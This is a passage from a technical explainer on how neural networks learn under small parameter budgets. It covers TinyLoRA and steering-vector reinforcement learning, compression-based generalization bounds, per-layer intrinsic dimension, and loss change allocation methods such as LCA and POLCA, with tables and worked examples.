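| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | – | 43.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Training just 13 parameters gave the 7B instruction-tuned model about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, and training 392 gave it 95%. The smaller model got only 29% of its gain from training 16 parameters. The mathematics model, which full training improved the most, was still 4.5 points short of the fully trained result with 100,000 parameters.

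The gain on GSM8K depends on the baseline. The same 7B model starts at 76% in one experiment and gains 15 points, but in the second experiment it starts at 88.2%, and training 13 parameters raises it to 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points. The harder tests are better evidence. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, training 13 parameters raised the score from 3.3% to 16.0%, compared with 20.0% from training all the weights.

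### Why reinforcement learning needs less capacity

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict a reference solution token by token. Training 13 parameters this way raised the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to only 83%, and training 120 raised it to 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed at least a million parameters to work well. Morris and colleagues think this is because the model is trained to reproduce everything in a written solution, including details such as wording and layout that don't affect whether it is correct. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is the reward, which carries at most one bit per answer.

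Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* quantifies the same argument. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has three million trainable parameters, more than enough to store that information. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with a rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

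This argument doesn't fully explain the result with 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold 208 bits, while the marks from three passes over GSM8K, with four answers per problem, supply up to 90,000 bits. The model must be able to improve a great deal while keeping only a tiny part of the information in those marks.

### What 13 numbers can change

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers. Larger updates tended to produce longer answers in their runs, but this alone doesn't show that length caused the gains.

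Steering vectors provide more direct evidence. A steering vector is a list of a few thousand trainable numbers added to a layer's output at every token, while all the model's weights stay frozen. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one such vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each of the original model's prompts raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

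So a large part of the improvement came from changing the first word, after which the untrained model could already produce a correct solution. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, where the last-layer vector favoured the word "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors at most other layers also helped, and the one at the second-to-last layer helped more than the one at the last. That vector worked mainly through the final feed-forward layer and favoured words that continue a calculation.

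*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors alone can match full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks. It concludes that this kind of training strengthens skills the model already has, though it notes that other tasks may need more capacity.

The differences between model families fit this explanation. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, some of the skill that appears after training 13 parameters could be familiarity with this kind of test.

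### A guarantee from a short description

An update with few parameters can be described in few bits, which makes it possible to bound the error on new data. For models trained in a random subspace, Aghajanyan and colleagues derived a bound on the extra error that grows like √(d/m), where m is now the number of training examples, and does not depend on the number of weights. But a bound of this kind is too loose to be useful for their own task. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take 6,624 bits, and with 3,700 examples the compression formula used earlier for MNIST only limits the gap between training error and true error to 79 percentage points.

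Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, got useful guarantees by using far more data and a very short description of the model's update. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first used reinforcement learning to train an ordinary LoRA version, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it token by token, and finally rounded each of the TinyLoRA version's trainable parameters to one of five values. This works because the bound depends on the length of the final update's description, not on the search that found it.

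Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and can answer the same problem differently each time. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as a separate input, drawn in advance. The answer is then fully determined by the problem, the random numbers and the update, and the usual proof goes through. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

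where m is the number of training problems, n the number of answers sampled for each, and C the length of the update in bits.

With the study's 456,285 mathematics problems, 64 answers each and δ = 0.05, an update of 5,000 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 points. A LoRA update of three million numbers, even at 2.3 bits each, would lower it by more than 100 points, leaving no guarantee. In the experiments, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

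With 95% confidence, the bound guarantees that the student's average accuracy on new problems from the same source is at least the stated figure. It does not apply to problems from other sources, for which Zhu and colleagues would need new labelled examples. It also does not cover the teacher, because the description of the teacher's update would be far too long. They have not shown that the method works for much larger models.

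### Where small updates fall short

All of these results are about adapting an existing model. The 13 numbers are useful only together with the 7.6 billion weights that Qwen's developers had already trained. Hu and colleagues did not expect low ranks to work for every task. They wrote that if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining data, retraining the whole model could certainly do better than LoRA at a small rank.

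The amount of data matters too. In the supervised experiments at Thinking Machines, low-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning at first, then more slowly, with lower ranks slowing sooner. The team attributes the slowdown to the adapter running out of capacity. Task difficulty may have a similar effect. *StAR* (2026), which trains models to find the object in an image that a question refers to, reports that raising the rank from 16 to 64 helped most on the harder questions. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a rank-8 LoRA did much worse than full fine-tuning on two coding benchmarks.

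Reinforcement learning doesn't always work with very few trainable parameters either. Yin and colleagues used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. The model averaged 40.5% on mathematics problems before this training and 44.9% after training all the weights. LoRA reached 43.9% at rank 16 but stayed at 40.5% at rank 1, and a method that trains only scaling vectors reached 40.7%. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum trainable capacity.

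Another possible explanation is that a model that already reasons at length has less to gain from a change of style. The learning rate may also have been too low for rank 1. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001 in their main runs, while Morris and colleagues tried seven values, up to 0.0002, and kept the best for each update size. Some methods in the comparison scored far below the untrained model's 40.5%, one of them at 22.3%. Too little capacity can't explain this, because leaving the weights unchanged would have scored higher, so the training must have gone wrong.

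The clearest failure so far involves multi-step procedures. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, fine-tuned Qwen models on synthetic customer-service conversations that follow a flowchart whose branches depend on what the customer has said. Another language model rated how well each conversation followed the procedure, from 1 to 5. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11, while LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54 at ranks from 16 to 128, with the lowest at the highest rank. On an insurance procedure with 55 steps, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10. Nearly all the LoRA conversations on travel booking reached some end point, but often by the wrong route. A second judge also rated full fine-tuning higher in every comparison, though by smaller margins.

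Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the full update being hard to approximate with a low-rank matrix. The best rank-128 approximation of the change in each matrix captured on average only 43% to 51% of the change's squared size, and they infer that no rank-128 adapter could have succeeded. But this only shows that LoRA could not copy the one solution that full fine-tuning found. Many weight settings may solve the task, and some may differ from the original weights by only a low-rank change. In Xu's experiments with small transformers, the size of a component was also a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. The behavioural result is stronger evidence than the matrix analysis, although the team tried only one learning rate for LoRA.

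This failure did not show up in the loss. On held-out travel conversations, LoRA at rank 32 reached a loss of 0.81 per token, against 0.89 for full fine-tuning, but it followed the procedure much worse. Splitting the loss by position in the conversation would not have exposed the failure either, because after three passes through the data LoRA had the lower loss in both the first four turns (0.25 against 0.28) and the last four (0.92 against 1.02). Thinking Machines used the loss to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning in supervised training, so its finding that the two perform equally well may not extend to the models' behavior.

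## What a small intrinsic dimension implies about single layers

In the customer-service experiment, the model with the lower loss behaved worse. There the loss missed a difference between two whole models. An argument from intrinsic dimension suggests that it is an even poorer guide to single layers:

1. Good performance fixes only a few combinations of weights, d_int of them.
2. The remaining combinations are free, so many weight settings perform equally well.
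3. These settings include many different states of any given layer.
4. The loss alone therefore cannot certify that a layer is in a good state.

If the solution set is flat, an intrinsic dimension of d_int means that the weights must satisfy d_int conditions. When every layer but one is held fixed at a solution, each condition removes at most one free direction from the remaining layer's p weights, so at least p − d_int free directions remain. With 750 conditions, the digit classifier has at least 156,250 free directions out of 157,000 in its first layer, 39,450 out of 40,200 in its second and 1,260 out of 2,010 in its last. These figures are rough, because real solution sets are curved. The count also guarantees less on harder tasks. The network that memorised random labels needed 190,000 dimensions, more than the 160,400 weights in each of four of its layers, so those layers may have no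 freedom.

The fourth step holds even without redundancy as long as the loss is above its minimum, because one number can't determine thousands of weights. Redundancy matters at the end of training. If a task had only one solution, a loss of zero would determine every weight in every layer, but when there are free directions, many weights remain undetermined even at zero loss.

### Two layers with one weight each

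Take a network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so that its output is abx. The desired output is 6x, and the single training example has x = 1, which gives the loss

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 6)²

Training starts at a = 1 and b = 5, with a loss of 0.5. The slope of the loss is b(ab − 6) = −5 for a and a(ab − 6) = −1 for b. In a small gradient step, each weight lowers the loss in proportion to its squared slope, so a accounts for 25/26, or about 96%, of the first step's reduction. The table shows the results with a learning rate of 0.01 when both weights train and when one is frozen.

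| Weights that train | Final a | Final b | Loss after one step | Steps until loss is below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.19 | 5.04 | 0.273 | 11 |
| Only a | 1.2 | 5 | 0.281 | 11 |
| Only b | 1 | 6 | 0.490 | 310 |

All three runs reach zero loss, and all three final networks multiply their input by 6, so they give the same output on every test input. The solutions form the curve ab = 6, which is one condition on two weights, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

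Other global metrics can be just as ambiguous. Swapping the starting values, so that a = 5 and b = 1, leaves the loss, the gradient norm and the norm of the weights unchanged at every step, but b now supplies 96% of the first gain.

The loss can still reveal some faults. If a bug froze the weight a, training would take 310 steps instead of 11. An engineer who knew the normal speed would notice, but could not tell from the loss which layer was stuck. If the bug froze b instead, the loss curve would look almost normal. If either weight were zero, the loss would be 18, so any lower loss shows that both layers pass a signal on. This inference fails in a ResNet, because each block adds its output to its input, which lets the signal bypass a dead layer.

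### Redundancy within layers and between them

The toy problem with ten groups of weights has far more redundancy than the two-weight network, but a loss of zero still means that every group has the correct sum. Its free directions all lie within groups. In the two-weight network, the only free direction runs between the layers, since a larger a can make up for a smaller b. A small intrinsic dimension doesn't show whether a network's redundancy lies within its layers or between them.

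A small intrinsic dimension doesn't imply that only a few layers learn. In random subspace training, every direction changes the weights in every layer at once. In the digit classifier, about 79% of a random direction's squared length lies in the first layer, 20% in the second and 1% in the last, because of the layers' sizes. A successful run with 750 directions therefore doesn't show which layers had to change.

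In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) trained fully connected networks on MNIST, each with three equally wide hidden layers of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted total is negative. To measure each layer's freedom directly, they held the other layers fixed and counted the independent directions in which the layer's weights could change without altering any output on 10,000 training images. The count assumes that each neuron stays on or off for the same images.

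This differs from a random-subspace threshold because it requires all the outputs to stay the same, which is much stricter than keeping 90% of the accuracy. The table gives the results after 500 passes through the data, averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the number of weights in the layer minus the number of free directions.

| Width | Weights per layer | Free, layer 2 | Free, layer 3 | Constrained, layer 2 | Constrained, layer 3 |
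|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,056 | 7% | 27% | 990 | 770 |
| 64 | 4,160 | 22% | 70% | 3,200 | 1,300 |
| 128 | 16,512 | 63% | 91% | 6,200 | 1,500 |
| 256 | 65,792 | 88% | 99% | 8,000 | 860 |

As the layers grew 62-fold, the number of constrained directions in the third layer stayed between about 770 and 1,500, so nearly every extra weight there became free, as in the 2018 sweep of whole networks. In the second layer the number rose about eightfold, so the same network can be much more redundant in one layer than in the next. The narrowest network fitted the training data less well than the others, so its row is harder to compare. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the free share was zero in the second layer and 97% in the fifth.

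Counting equations would not lead us to expect this freedom, because the network of width 128 has only 67,210 weights, while 10,000 images with ten outputs each impose 100,000 conditions. In the hidden layers, 94% to 99% of the free directions remained free when the researchers added 10,000 new images, so the freedom isn't specific to the original ones. The weights could usually move at least 100 times as far in the free directions as in ordinary random directions before the outputs changed noticeably.

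In the networks of width 128, the free share of the third layer rose from 48% after 40 to 50 passes to 91% after 500, while accuracy on new images stayed between 97.3% and 97.7%. The training loss fell by a factor of 4 to 9 over the same period, but neither steady accuracy nor a falling loss shows that most of a layer's weights have stopped mattering.

After 500 passes, 42 to 52 of the 128 neurons in the second layer and 75 to 86 in the third output zero for all 10,000 images. The incoming weights of these silent neurons can change without any effect, as long as the neurons stay silent. These weights accounted for more than half of the second layer's free directions and about two thirds of the third layer's. Earlier in training, nearly all the other free directions in the second layer came from neurons that responded to only some of the images.

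This weakens the third step of the argument. Changing the incoming weights of a silent neuron changes the layer's state but not its output. Many weight settings may therefore produce the same behaviour, so an engineer who cares about what a layer computes has fewer states to distinguish than the dimension count implies.

Trade-offs between layers, as in the two-weight example, were a small part of the redundancy. In three networks of width 64, 94% to 95% of all free directions involved only one layer. Most of the rest were rescalings, in which the weights into a neuron grow and the weights out of it shrink to match.

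However, free directions in different layers cannot always be combined. In a network trained on only 1,000 images, the layers had 13,034 free directions in total when each was considered separately, but changing several layers at once could spoil the outputs. Lanzillotta and Hofmann could combine 6,719 of these directions when they worked from the first layer to the last, and 7,999 in the opposite order.

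It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. The researchers found many nearly free directions with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but no exactly free ones. In the last layers of a vision transformer fine-tuned on satellite and aerial photographs, they identified 6,190 free directions among 4.8 million weights but could not count them all.

### Measuring the dimension of one layer

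In 2018, Li and colleagues suggested that one could measure the intrinsic dimension of part of a larger network. They expected this to describe the part in more detail than the whole system's accuracy does, especially when the system is built from separately designed modules. Even whole networks can differ in ways that their accuracy doesn't show. For example, Shoaib and Li found that ALIGNN had a lower error than DimeNet++ on vibration frequencies (73 against 87) but lost more of its performance when they confined it to some of the smaller subspaces.

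Li and colleagues did not apply their procedure to parts of a network, and there appears to be no published study through 2026 that applies it to one layer at a time. Doing so is simple in principle. One would freeze the other layers, draw random directions in the weights of the chosen layer, and increase their number until the network reaches the threshold.

A single layer's intrinsic dimension would depend on what the other layers do. In the two-weight example, if b is frozen at 5, a has to reach 1.2, so the first layer has dimension 1. If b can train freely, a doesn't have to move, so the dimension is 0. If b is frozen at 0, no value of a works. A study would therefore have to specify whether the other layers are frozen at random weights, frozen at trained weights, or still training. The layers' dimensions also need not add up to the network's. In the example, each layer has dimension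 1 when the other weight is frozen at its starting value, but the whole network has dimension 1 rather than 2.

Cheng and colleagues propose a shortcut that uses curvature. They would divide the permitted loss among the layers and calculate a dimension for each one from its own block of the Hessian, leaving out the entries that link different layers. At the solution a = 1.2, b = 5, the full Hessian of the two-weight loss is

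| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 25 | 6 |
| **b** | 6 | 1.44 |

The full matrix has eigenvalues 26.44 and 0, so one direction is constrained and one is free. Setting the two entries of 6, which link the layers, to zero changes the eigenvalues to 25 and 1.44, and both directions then look constrained. None of this network's redundancy would show up if we took the shortcut of ignoring those entries.

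Their default, like that of Gressmann and colleagues, is to divide one total among the layers in proportion to parameter count. For the digit classifier, this rule would split 750 dimensions into 591 for the first layer, 151 for the second and 8 for the last, regardless of what each layer needed. It did no harm in the one network where Cheng and colleagues compared it with a single subspace, but a different division might have needed fewer dimensions.

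Researchers have measured the older kind of intrinsic dimension, which describes activations, layer by layer. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, it peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six models, although their activations had between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. These measurements don't show whether a layer is still learning.

### When one number may be enough

The ambiguity may be harmless if only the network's output matters, since the three final states in the two-weight example compute the same function. The difference between them matters if training continues. The sharpness at a solution is a² + b², which is about 26 at (1.2, 5) and 37 at (1, 6), so the highest stable learning rates (2 divided by the sharpness) are 0.076 and 0.054. With a learning rate of 0.06, a small disturbance would die out at the first solution and grow at the second. Sharpness, which is also a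 global metric, would distinguish these two solutions, but not (1.2, 5) from (5, 1.2).

A global metric may also be enough if layers learn in step. Lan and colleagues found some evidence of this in image classifiers. Suppose the weights move along a known straight line, θ₀ + t·v, and the loss falls steadily as t increases. The loss then determines t, which determines the weights of every layer. The same holds for a known curve. In the two-weight example, training both weights with very small steps keeps b² − a² at 24. When the loss has fallen to 0.125, ab = 5.5, and the two equations together give a ≈ 1.10 and b ≈ 5.02.

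The networks that Xu trained on three arithmetic tasks provide some evidence of such coordination. The training path needed few directions, even though the change in each matrix had nearly full rank. Removing any one of the first three path directions from the final weights ruined performance on all three tasks. This suggests that each direction is a joint change to many matrices, and that every task depends on it.

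But a layer's weights can be inferred from the loss only if the path is known in advance, and a fault can change the path. If b is frozen at 5, the weights no longer follow the rule b² − a² = 24. The loss still falls below 0.001 in 11 steps, so an engineer who relied on the rule would wrongly conclude that b had moved to about 5.04.

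## Measurements that split the loss change among layers and directions

An engineer can measure what each layer did instead of inferring it from the loss. Training software computes each weight's gradient and how far the weight moves, which is enough to divide a change in the loss among the weights.

### Gradient times movement

Loss change allocation (LCA), the method that Lan and colleagues applied to image classifiers, gives each weight a share of the loss change at every training step:

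share of weight i = g_i × (new θ_i − old θ_i)

where g_i is the slope of the loss for that weight. A negative share means that the weight's movement lowered the loss, and the team then counts the weight as helping. A positive share means that it hurt. A weight that stays still gets zero, and so does a weight that moves while its slope is zero. Adding the shares of all the weights in a layer gives the layer's share for that step, and adding those over all the steps gives the layer's total for the run.

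The slope is computed from the loss over the whole training set, but the optimiser chooses the movement from small batches and, with momentum, partly from older gradients, so a weight can move in a direction that increases that loss.

The shares add up to the whole because of the chain rule. Along a smooth path, the loss changes at a rate that is a sum with one term per weight, its slope times its speed. Integrating each term along the path gives

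L(θ_end) − L(θ_start) = sum over all weights i of ∫ g_i dθ_i

This equation is exact, but training moves in steps, and multiplying the slope at the start of a step by the step's length treats the slope as constant. The loss usually curves upwards, so this overstates the drop. In the first step of the two-weight example, the shares of −0.25 and −0.01 add up to a drop of 0.26, but the loss falls by only 0.227. The errors are much larger in real networks. For a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, the formula overestimated the total drop in the loss by 1,190%.

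Lan and colleagues therefore also compute the gradient at the midpoint of each step. They replace g_i with an average of the slopes at the start, midpoint and end, weighted 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 (Simpson's rule). This changes the two shares in the example to −0.218 and −0.009, which add up to the true drop. In the ResNet it cut the error in the total to 0.03%. If the sum of the shares for a step still differs from the real change by 0.001 or more, they divide the step more finely.

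*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) had already used this integral to estimate how much each weight matters to a task, but with the gradient from the same small batch used to compute each training step. This typically overestimates a weight's contribution, because a step computed from one batch lowers the loss on that batch more than the loss on the full data.

### Half the weights move the wrong way

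Lan and colleagues trained four main networks, with between 84,000 and 1.4 million weights, three times with each optimiser. The table shows the average proportion of weights that helped at a given step, excluding weights whose share of the loss change was zero.

| Network | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, all-convolutional | 51.1% | 50.2% |
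| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Almost half of the weights therefore raised the loss at a typical step, and the split was similar within each layer. No group of weights lowered the loss much more often than the rest. *Introducing LCA* (Zhou, Liu and Lan, 2019) reports that the ResNet weights that lowered it most often did so at 53% of the steps, and those that lowered it least often at 48%.

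Much of this comes from the same kind of oscillation already seen along steep directions. A weight's movement lowers the loss as it goes down one side of a valley, then raises the loss after momentum carries it past the bottom, until the weight reverses direction. Weights in the ResNet reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average, and their slopes changed sign every 9.5 steps. The network learns because the positive and negative shares don't quite cancel. A few very large shares, both positive and negative, also account for much more of the total than they would under a normal distribution.

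The percentage of helpful weights is a poor way to judge a training run. In the ResNet, it stayed barely above 50% even while the loss was falling fastest. Training with batches of 5,000 images raised it to 56%, but the network then did much worse on test images.

### Layers that raise the loss

In the two MNIST networks, every layer lowered the loss over the run. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the first and last layers raised it and all the others lowered it. This held over ten runs, and the probability of such a result arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000 for each of the two layers. The first layer lowered the loss for a few hundred steps before it began to raise it more and more.

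Lan and colleagues found that freezing the first layer, which had raised the loss during training, did not improve the final loss. When they froze it at its random starting weights, its share of the loss change was zero, but the other layers, especially the next two, lowered the loss by less than before. Letting the first layer train until its total contribution to the loss change was at its lowest, then freezing it there, did not help either.

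Freezing the last layer improved both training loss and test loss across ten runs. The neighbouring layers again reduced the loss less, but the gain from the last layer more than made up for it. Training the last layer with a tenth of the usual learning rate had a similar effect.

In the all-convolutional network, the last layer also raised the loss under SGD, but freezing it made the final loss worse. A layer with a positive total may therefore be worth trying to freeze, but the total alone can't predict whether that will help. It describes a run in which all the layers were training, and the other layers train differently when one is frozen.

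The pattern also varied with the network and the optimiser. The last layer also hurt in a ResNet trained on MNIST, so CIFAR-10 was not the cause. Several layers hurt in two networks modelled on VGG, an older convolutional design. With Adam, the ResNet's first layer always hurt and its last two sometimes did, while no layer of the all-convolutional network hurt.

#### Why a layer might lag

Lan and colleagues suggest that the last layer drifts in the wrong direction because it oscillates slightly behind the others. Random batches can't explain the drift. A batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, so a step against it should on average lower the loss. Oscillation alone should not cause a drift either.

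As a late layer climbs the side of its valley, it raises the loss. Meanwhile, the other layers adjust in ways that tend to flatten the valley. The slope is then gentler when the late layer comes back down, so it lowers the loss by less than it raised it. Over many cycles, the layer's total contribution to the loss change is positive.

The team tested the idea by varying the last layer's momentum. With momentum μ, an update uses gradients that are on average μ/(1 − μ) steps old, which is 9 steps for the usual value of 0.9. They kept every other layer at 0.9 and lowered the last layer's momentum so that its delay fell from 9 steps to 0. The last layer went from raising the loss to strongly lowering it, and its total loss change varied almost linearly with the delay. As it improved, the neighbouring layers got worse, and eventually some of them raised the loss.

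Lowering a layer's momentum also shortens its effective steps if the learning rate stays the same. But shorter steps can't be the whole explanation, because cutting the last layer's learning rate tenfold made it behave much like a frozen layer, with a total near zero. The test is good evidence for the lag explanation in this ResNet, but it doesn't show why the last layer lags when all the layers have the same momentum. The team did not report the same test for the other networks.

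### Layers that learn at the same moments

A layer's shares also show when it learns. Lan and colleagues looked for peaks, the steps at which a layer lowered the loss by more than at the step before or after, and kept the 20 largest for each layer. In the fully connected MNIST network, 12 of the 20 peaks fell on the same step in all three layers.

They then repeated this for the loss on each of the ten digits. On average, 9.4 peaks per digit lined up across all three layers, compared with only 0.4 when they shifted each layer's peaks at random by up to two steps. The layers therefore learn together to within a step or two. The alignment was looser in the ResNet, which has many more layers. At least half of its layers peaked together on an average of 5.8 steps per class during the first 400 steps.

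The gradients and movements of different layers also peaked together, but in different patterns from the shares. The team concluded that both contribute. The layers probably peak together because backpropagation starts from the same output error for every layer. In the two-weight example, both slopes contain the factor ab − 6.

This partly supports the use of global metrics. If all the layers make their largest gains at the same steps, a sharp drop in the total loss marks a moment when each of them was learning. But the timing of the largest gains does not show how much a layer learns over a run, or even whether it helps. The ResNet had synchronised peaks, but two of its layers raised the loss.

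### What the shares leave out

The change in the loss between two weight settings is the same for every route between them, but how that change is divided among the weights depends on the route. Take the loss (xy)² and move from x = y = 1 to x = y = 0. If x moves first, the loss falls from 1 to 0 before y moves, so x gets all the credit. If y moves first, y gets all the credit, and if they move together at the same speed, each gets half. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) describes the same problem in a related technique that divides a network's output among the pixels of an image.

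LCA allocates the loss change along the path the optimiser took, so each layer's share is specific to that training run. Two runs could end at identical weights and still give a layer different totals. A layer's total therefore measures what it contributed to the loss change during training, and doesn't show whether its final weights are good.

A layer can also do useful work that does not yet change the loss. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* that the loss on algorithmic tasks barely improved over large ranges of compute and then fell abruptly. Before the fall, the models had already formed internal features that represent intermediate steps of the calculation, and removing individual features damaged performance. While the loss is flat, the layers' shares of the loss change add up to almost zero, and a layer that is building a necessary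 feature may get no credit.

LCA is slow to compute because it needs the gradient over the whole training set at every step, at the midpoint as well as the endpoints. For the ResNet, with 273,000 weights, this took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GPU. Lan and colleagues tested LCA only on small image classifiers, trained without common techniques such as weight decay and a falling learning rate.

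### Shares in language models

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, reduced the method's computation enough to use it on translation models. At each step, they replaced the gradient over the full data with the gradient on a fresh random batch, and they averaged the results over 15 steps. This only doubled the training time. Because the fresh batch is not the one used to compute the training step, this approach should avoid the overestimate in the 2017 method.

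To check the approximation, they ran the full calculation on a training set of only 10,000 sentences. The two versions put about 95% of all pairs of model parts in the same order, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.905.

A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Averaged per weight, the first and last encoder layers lowered the loss most, and decoder layers contributed more the closer they were to the output. The word embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each word, contributed very little, and most of that came from frequent words. Rare words pull the embedding average down because their embeddings get few useful updates.

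Eichin, Du and colleagues (*ExPLAIND*, 2025) extended this kind of accounting to AdamW and traced each change back to the training examples as well as the weights. They evaluated the gradient at 100 points within each step instead of three. They had only 37 saved checkpoints of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, so they simulated one training step at each checkpoint and divided the resulting change in loss on unseen text. The shares added up to the true change with an average error of less than 0.01%. This took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one GPU.

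Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement in EuroLLM came from the feed-forward layers, especially those near the output. After that, the attention layers and the lower and middle parts of the network contributed relatively more. In a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, the output layer dominated while the model memorised its training examples. The layers between the embeddings and the output became influential later, and the embeddings came last. The layers of a network may therefore peak at the same steps while, over a longer period, most of the learning moves from one layer to another, a shift that the total loss does not show.

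The EuroLLM results describe single simulated steps at widely spaced checkpoints, so they do not cover what happened between checkpoints. The team also warns that the method is not designed to give causal explanations.

A later study, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), examined how the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, come to repeat training text word for word. It ranked individual weights by how much they had lowered the loss on memorised text, and the input embeddings dominated the list. Setting those weights to zero damaged the model's general performance as much as its memorisation. Among the remaining weights, zeroing a tiny fraction with the largest shares removed the memorised text and changed the loss on other text only modestly. The shares were useful for finding candidate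 weights, but an intervention was needed to tell which ones caused the memorisation.

The layer-level results depend on how often a text appeared in the training data. Updates from other training data kept raising the loss on passages that appeared more than five times, most clearly in the lowest four layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. The model retained these passages only because it kept seeing them. For memorised passages that appeared five times or fewer, other updates raised the loss much less. Summing the loss change over all layers and training examples would combine learning and forgetting into one number.

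The team also tested whether such measurements improve predictions made from the loss alone. They trained a simple classifier on 128 passages to predict, from a checkpoint at step 10,000, which passages the finished model could recite. Adding the measurements to the loss raised accuracy from 84.4% to 90.6% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 77.3% to 88.3% for the largest model. The added measurements described the whole model, including how well the update from a passage matched the passage's own gradient, so the gain did not come from splitting by layer. The method leaves out momentum and has to estimate part of AdamW's internal state, because the Pythia developers did not publish it.

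### Splitting by example and direction

The loss averages over examples as well as layers, which can hide opposing changes. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) describes "zero-sum learning", in which the gradients of different examples come to oppose each other, so progress on some examples cancels progress on others.

Averaging can also hide sudden progress. If a model learns many skills abruptly but at different times, the sum of all the drops in loss looks like a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces projection oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), a method for finding these drops. Unlike LCA, POLCA treats each example separately, assigns shares of the loss change to directions in weight space instead of single weights, and adds a curvature term to the formula.

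The method has three stages:

1. **Basis.** Choose a set of directions at right angles to one another. At each of a series of checkpoints, compute the Hessian of the loss, remove the directions already chosen, and add the direction of greatest curvature that remains.
2. **Decomposition.** For each example x and direction b, calculate how much the movement along b changed the loss on x between one checkpoint and the next. Adding these changes up over time gives a separate loss curve for every pair of example and direction.
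3. **Clustering.** For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes. The assumption is that examples whose loss changes at the same time along the same direction depend on the same skill.

In the second stage, the share is

share of direction b = (slope of x's loss along b) × m + ½ × (curvature of x's loss along b) × m²

where m is the distance the weights moved along b. The first term is the LCA formula applied to a direction. The second corrects for curvature, which could be large because the directions come from the Hessian. Computing the curvature for every example would be too expensive, so the team estimates it by scaling the curvature for the whole dataset. The correction turned out to matter little.

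Training oscillates along many steep directions without making lasting progress, so the team discards any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run. For each remaining direction, the team also drops the examples whose loss rises along that direction.

LCA's shares for all the weights add up to the full change in the loss. POLCA uses a few dozen directions out of millions, so its shares add up to the full change only if nearly all the useful movement lies along those directions. The experiments that removed the dominant part of each update give reason to doubt that it does, although they may not apply directly to POLCA, which collects directions from the whole run and filters them.

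#### A test with a known answer

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task where they knew the skills in advance. They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers. To get the tens digit of 357 + 268, for example, the model has to add 5, 6 and the 1 carried from the ones column. Each digit position is one skill, and carrying is another. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 problems and used 50 directions, one for every 200 training steps.

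Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by position, but not by whether they need a carry. To measure how well the clusters captured carrying, the team took the cluster with the highest proportion of digits that need a carry. It also counted the clusters with a hidden breakthrough, meaning their curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss has already levelled off.

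| Curves used for clustering | Highest proportion of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each digit | 0.514 | 0% |
| LCA for 50 single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA, Hessian directions | 0.973 | 35.5% |

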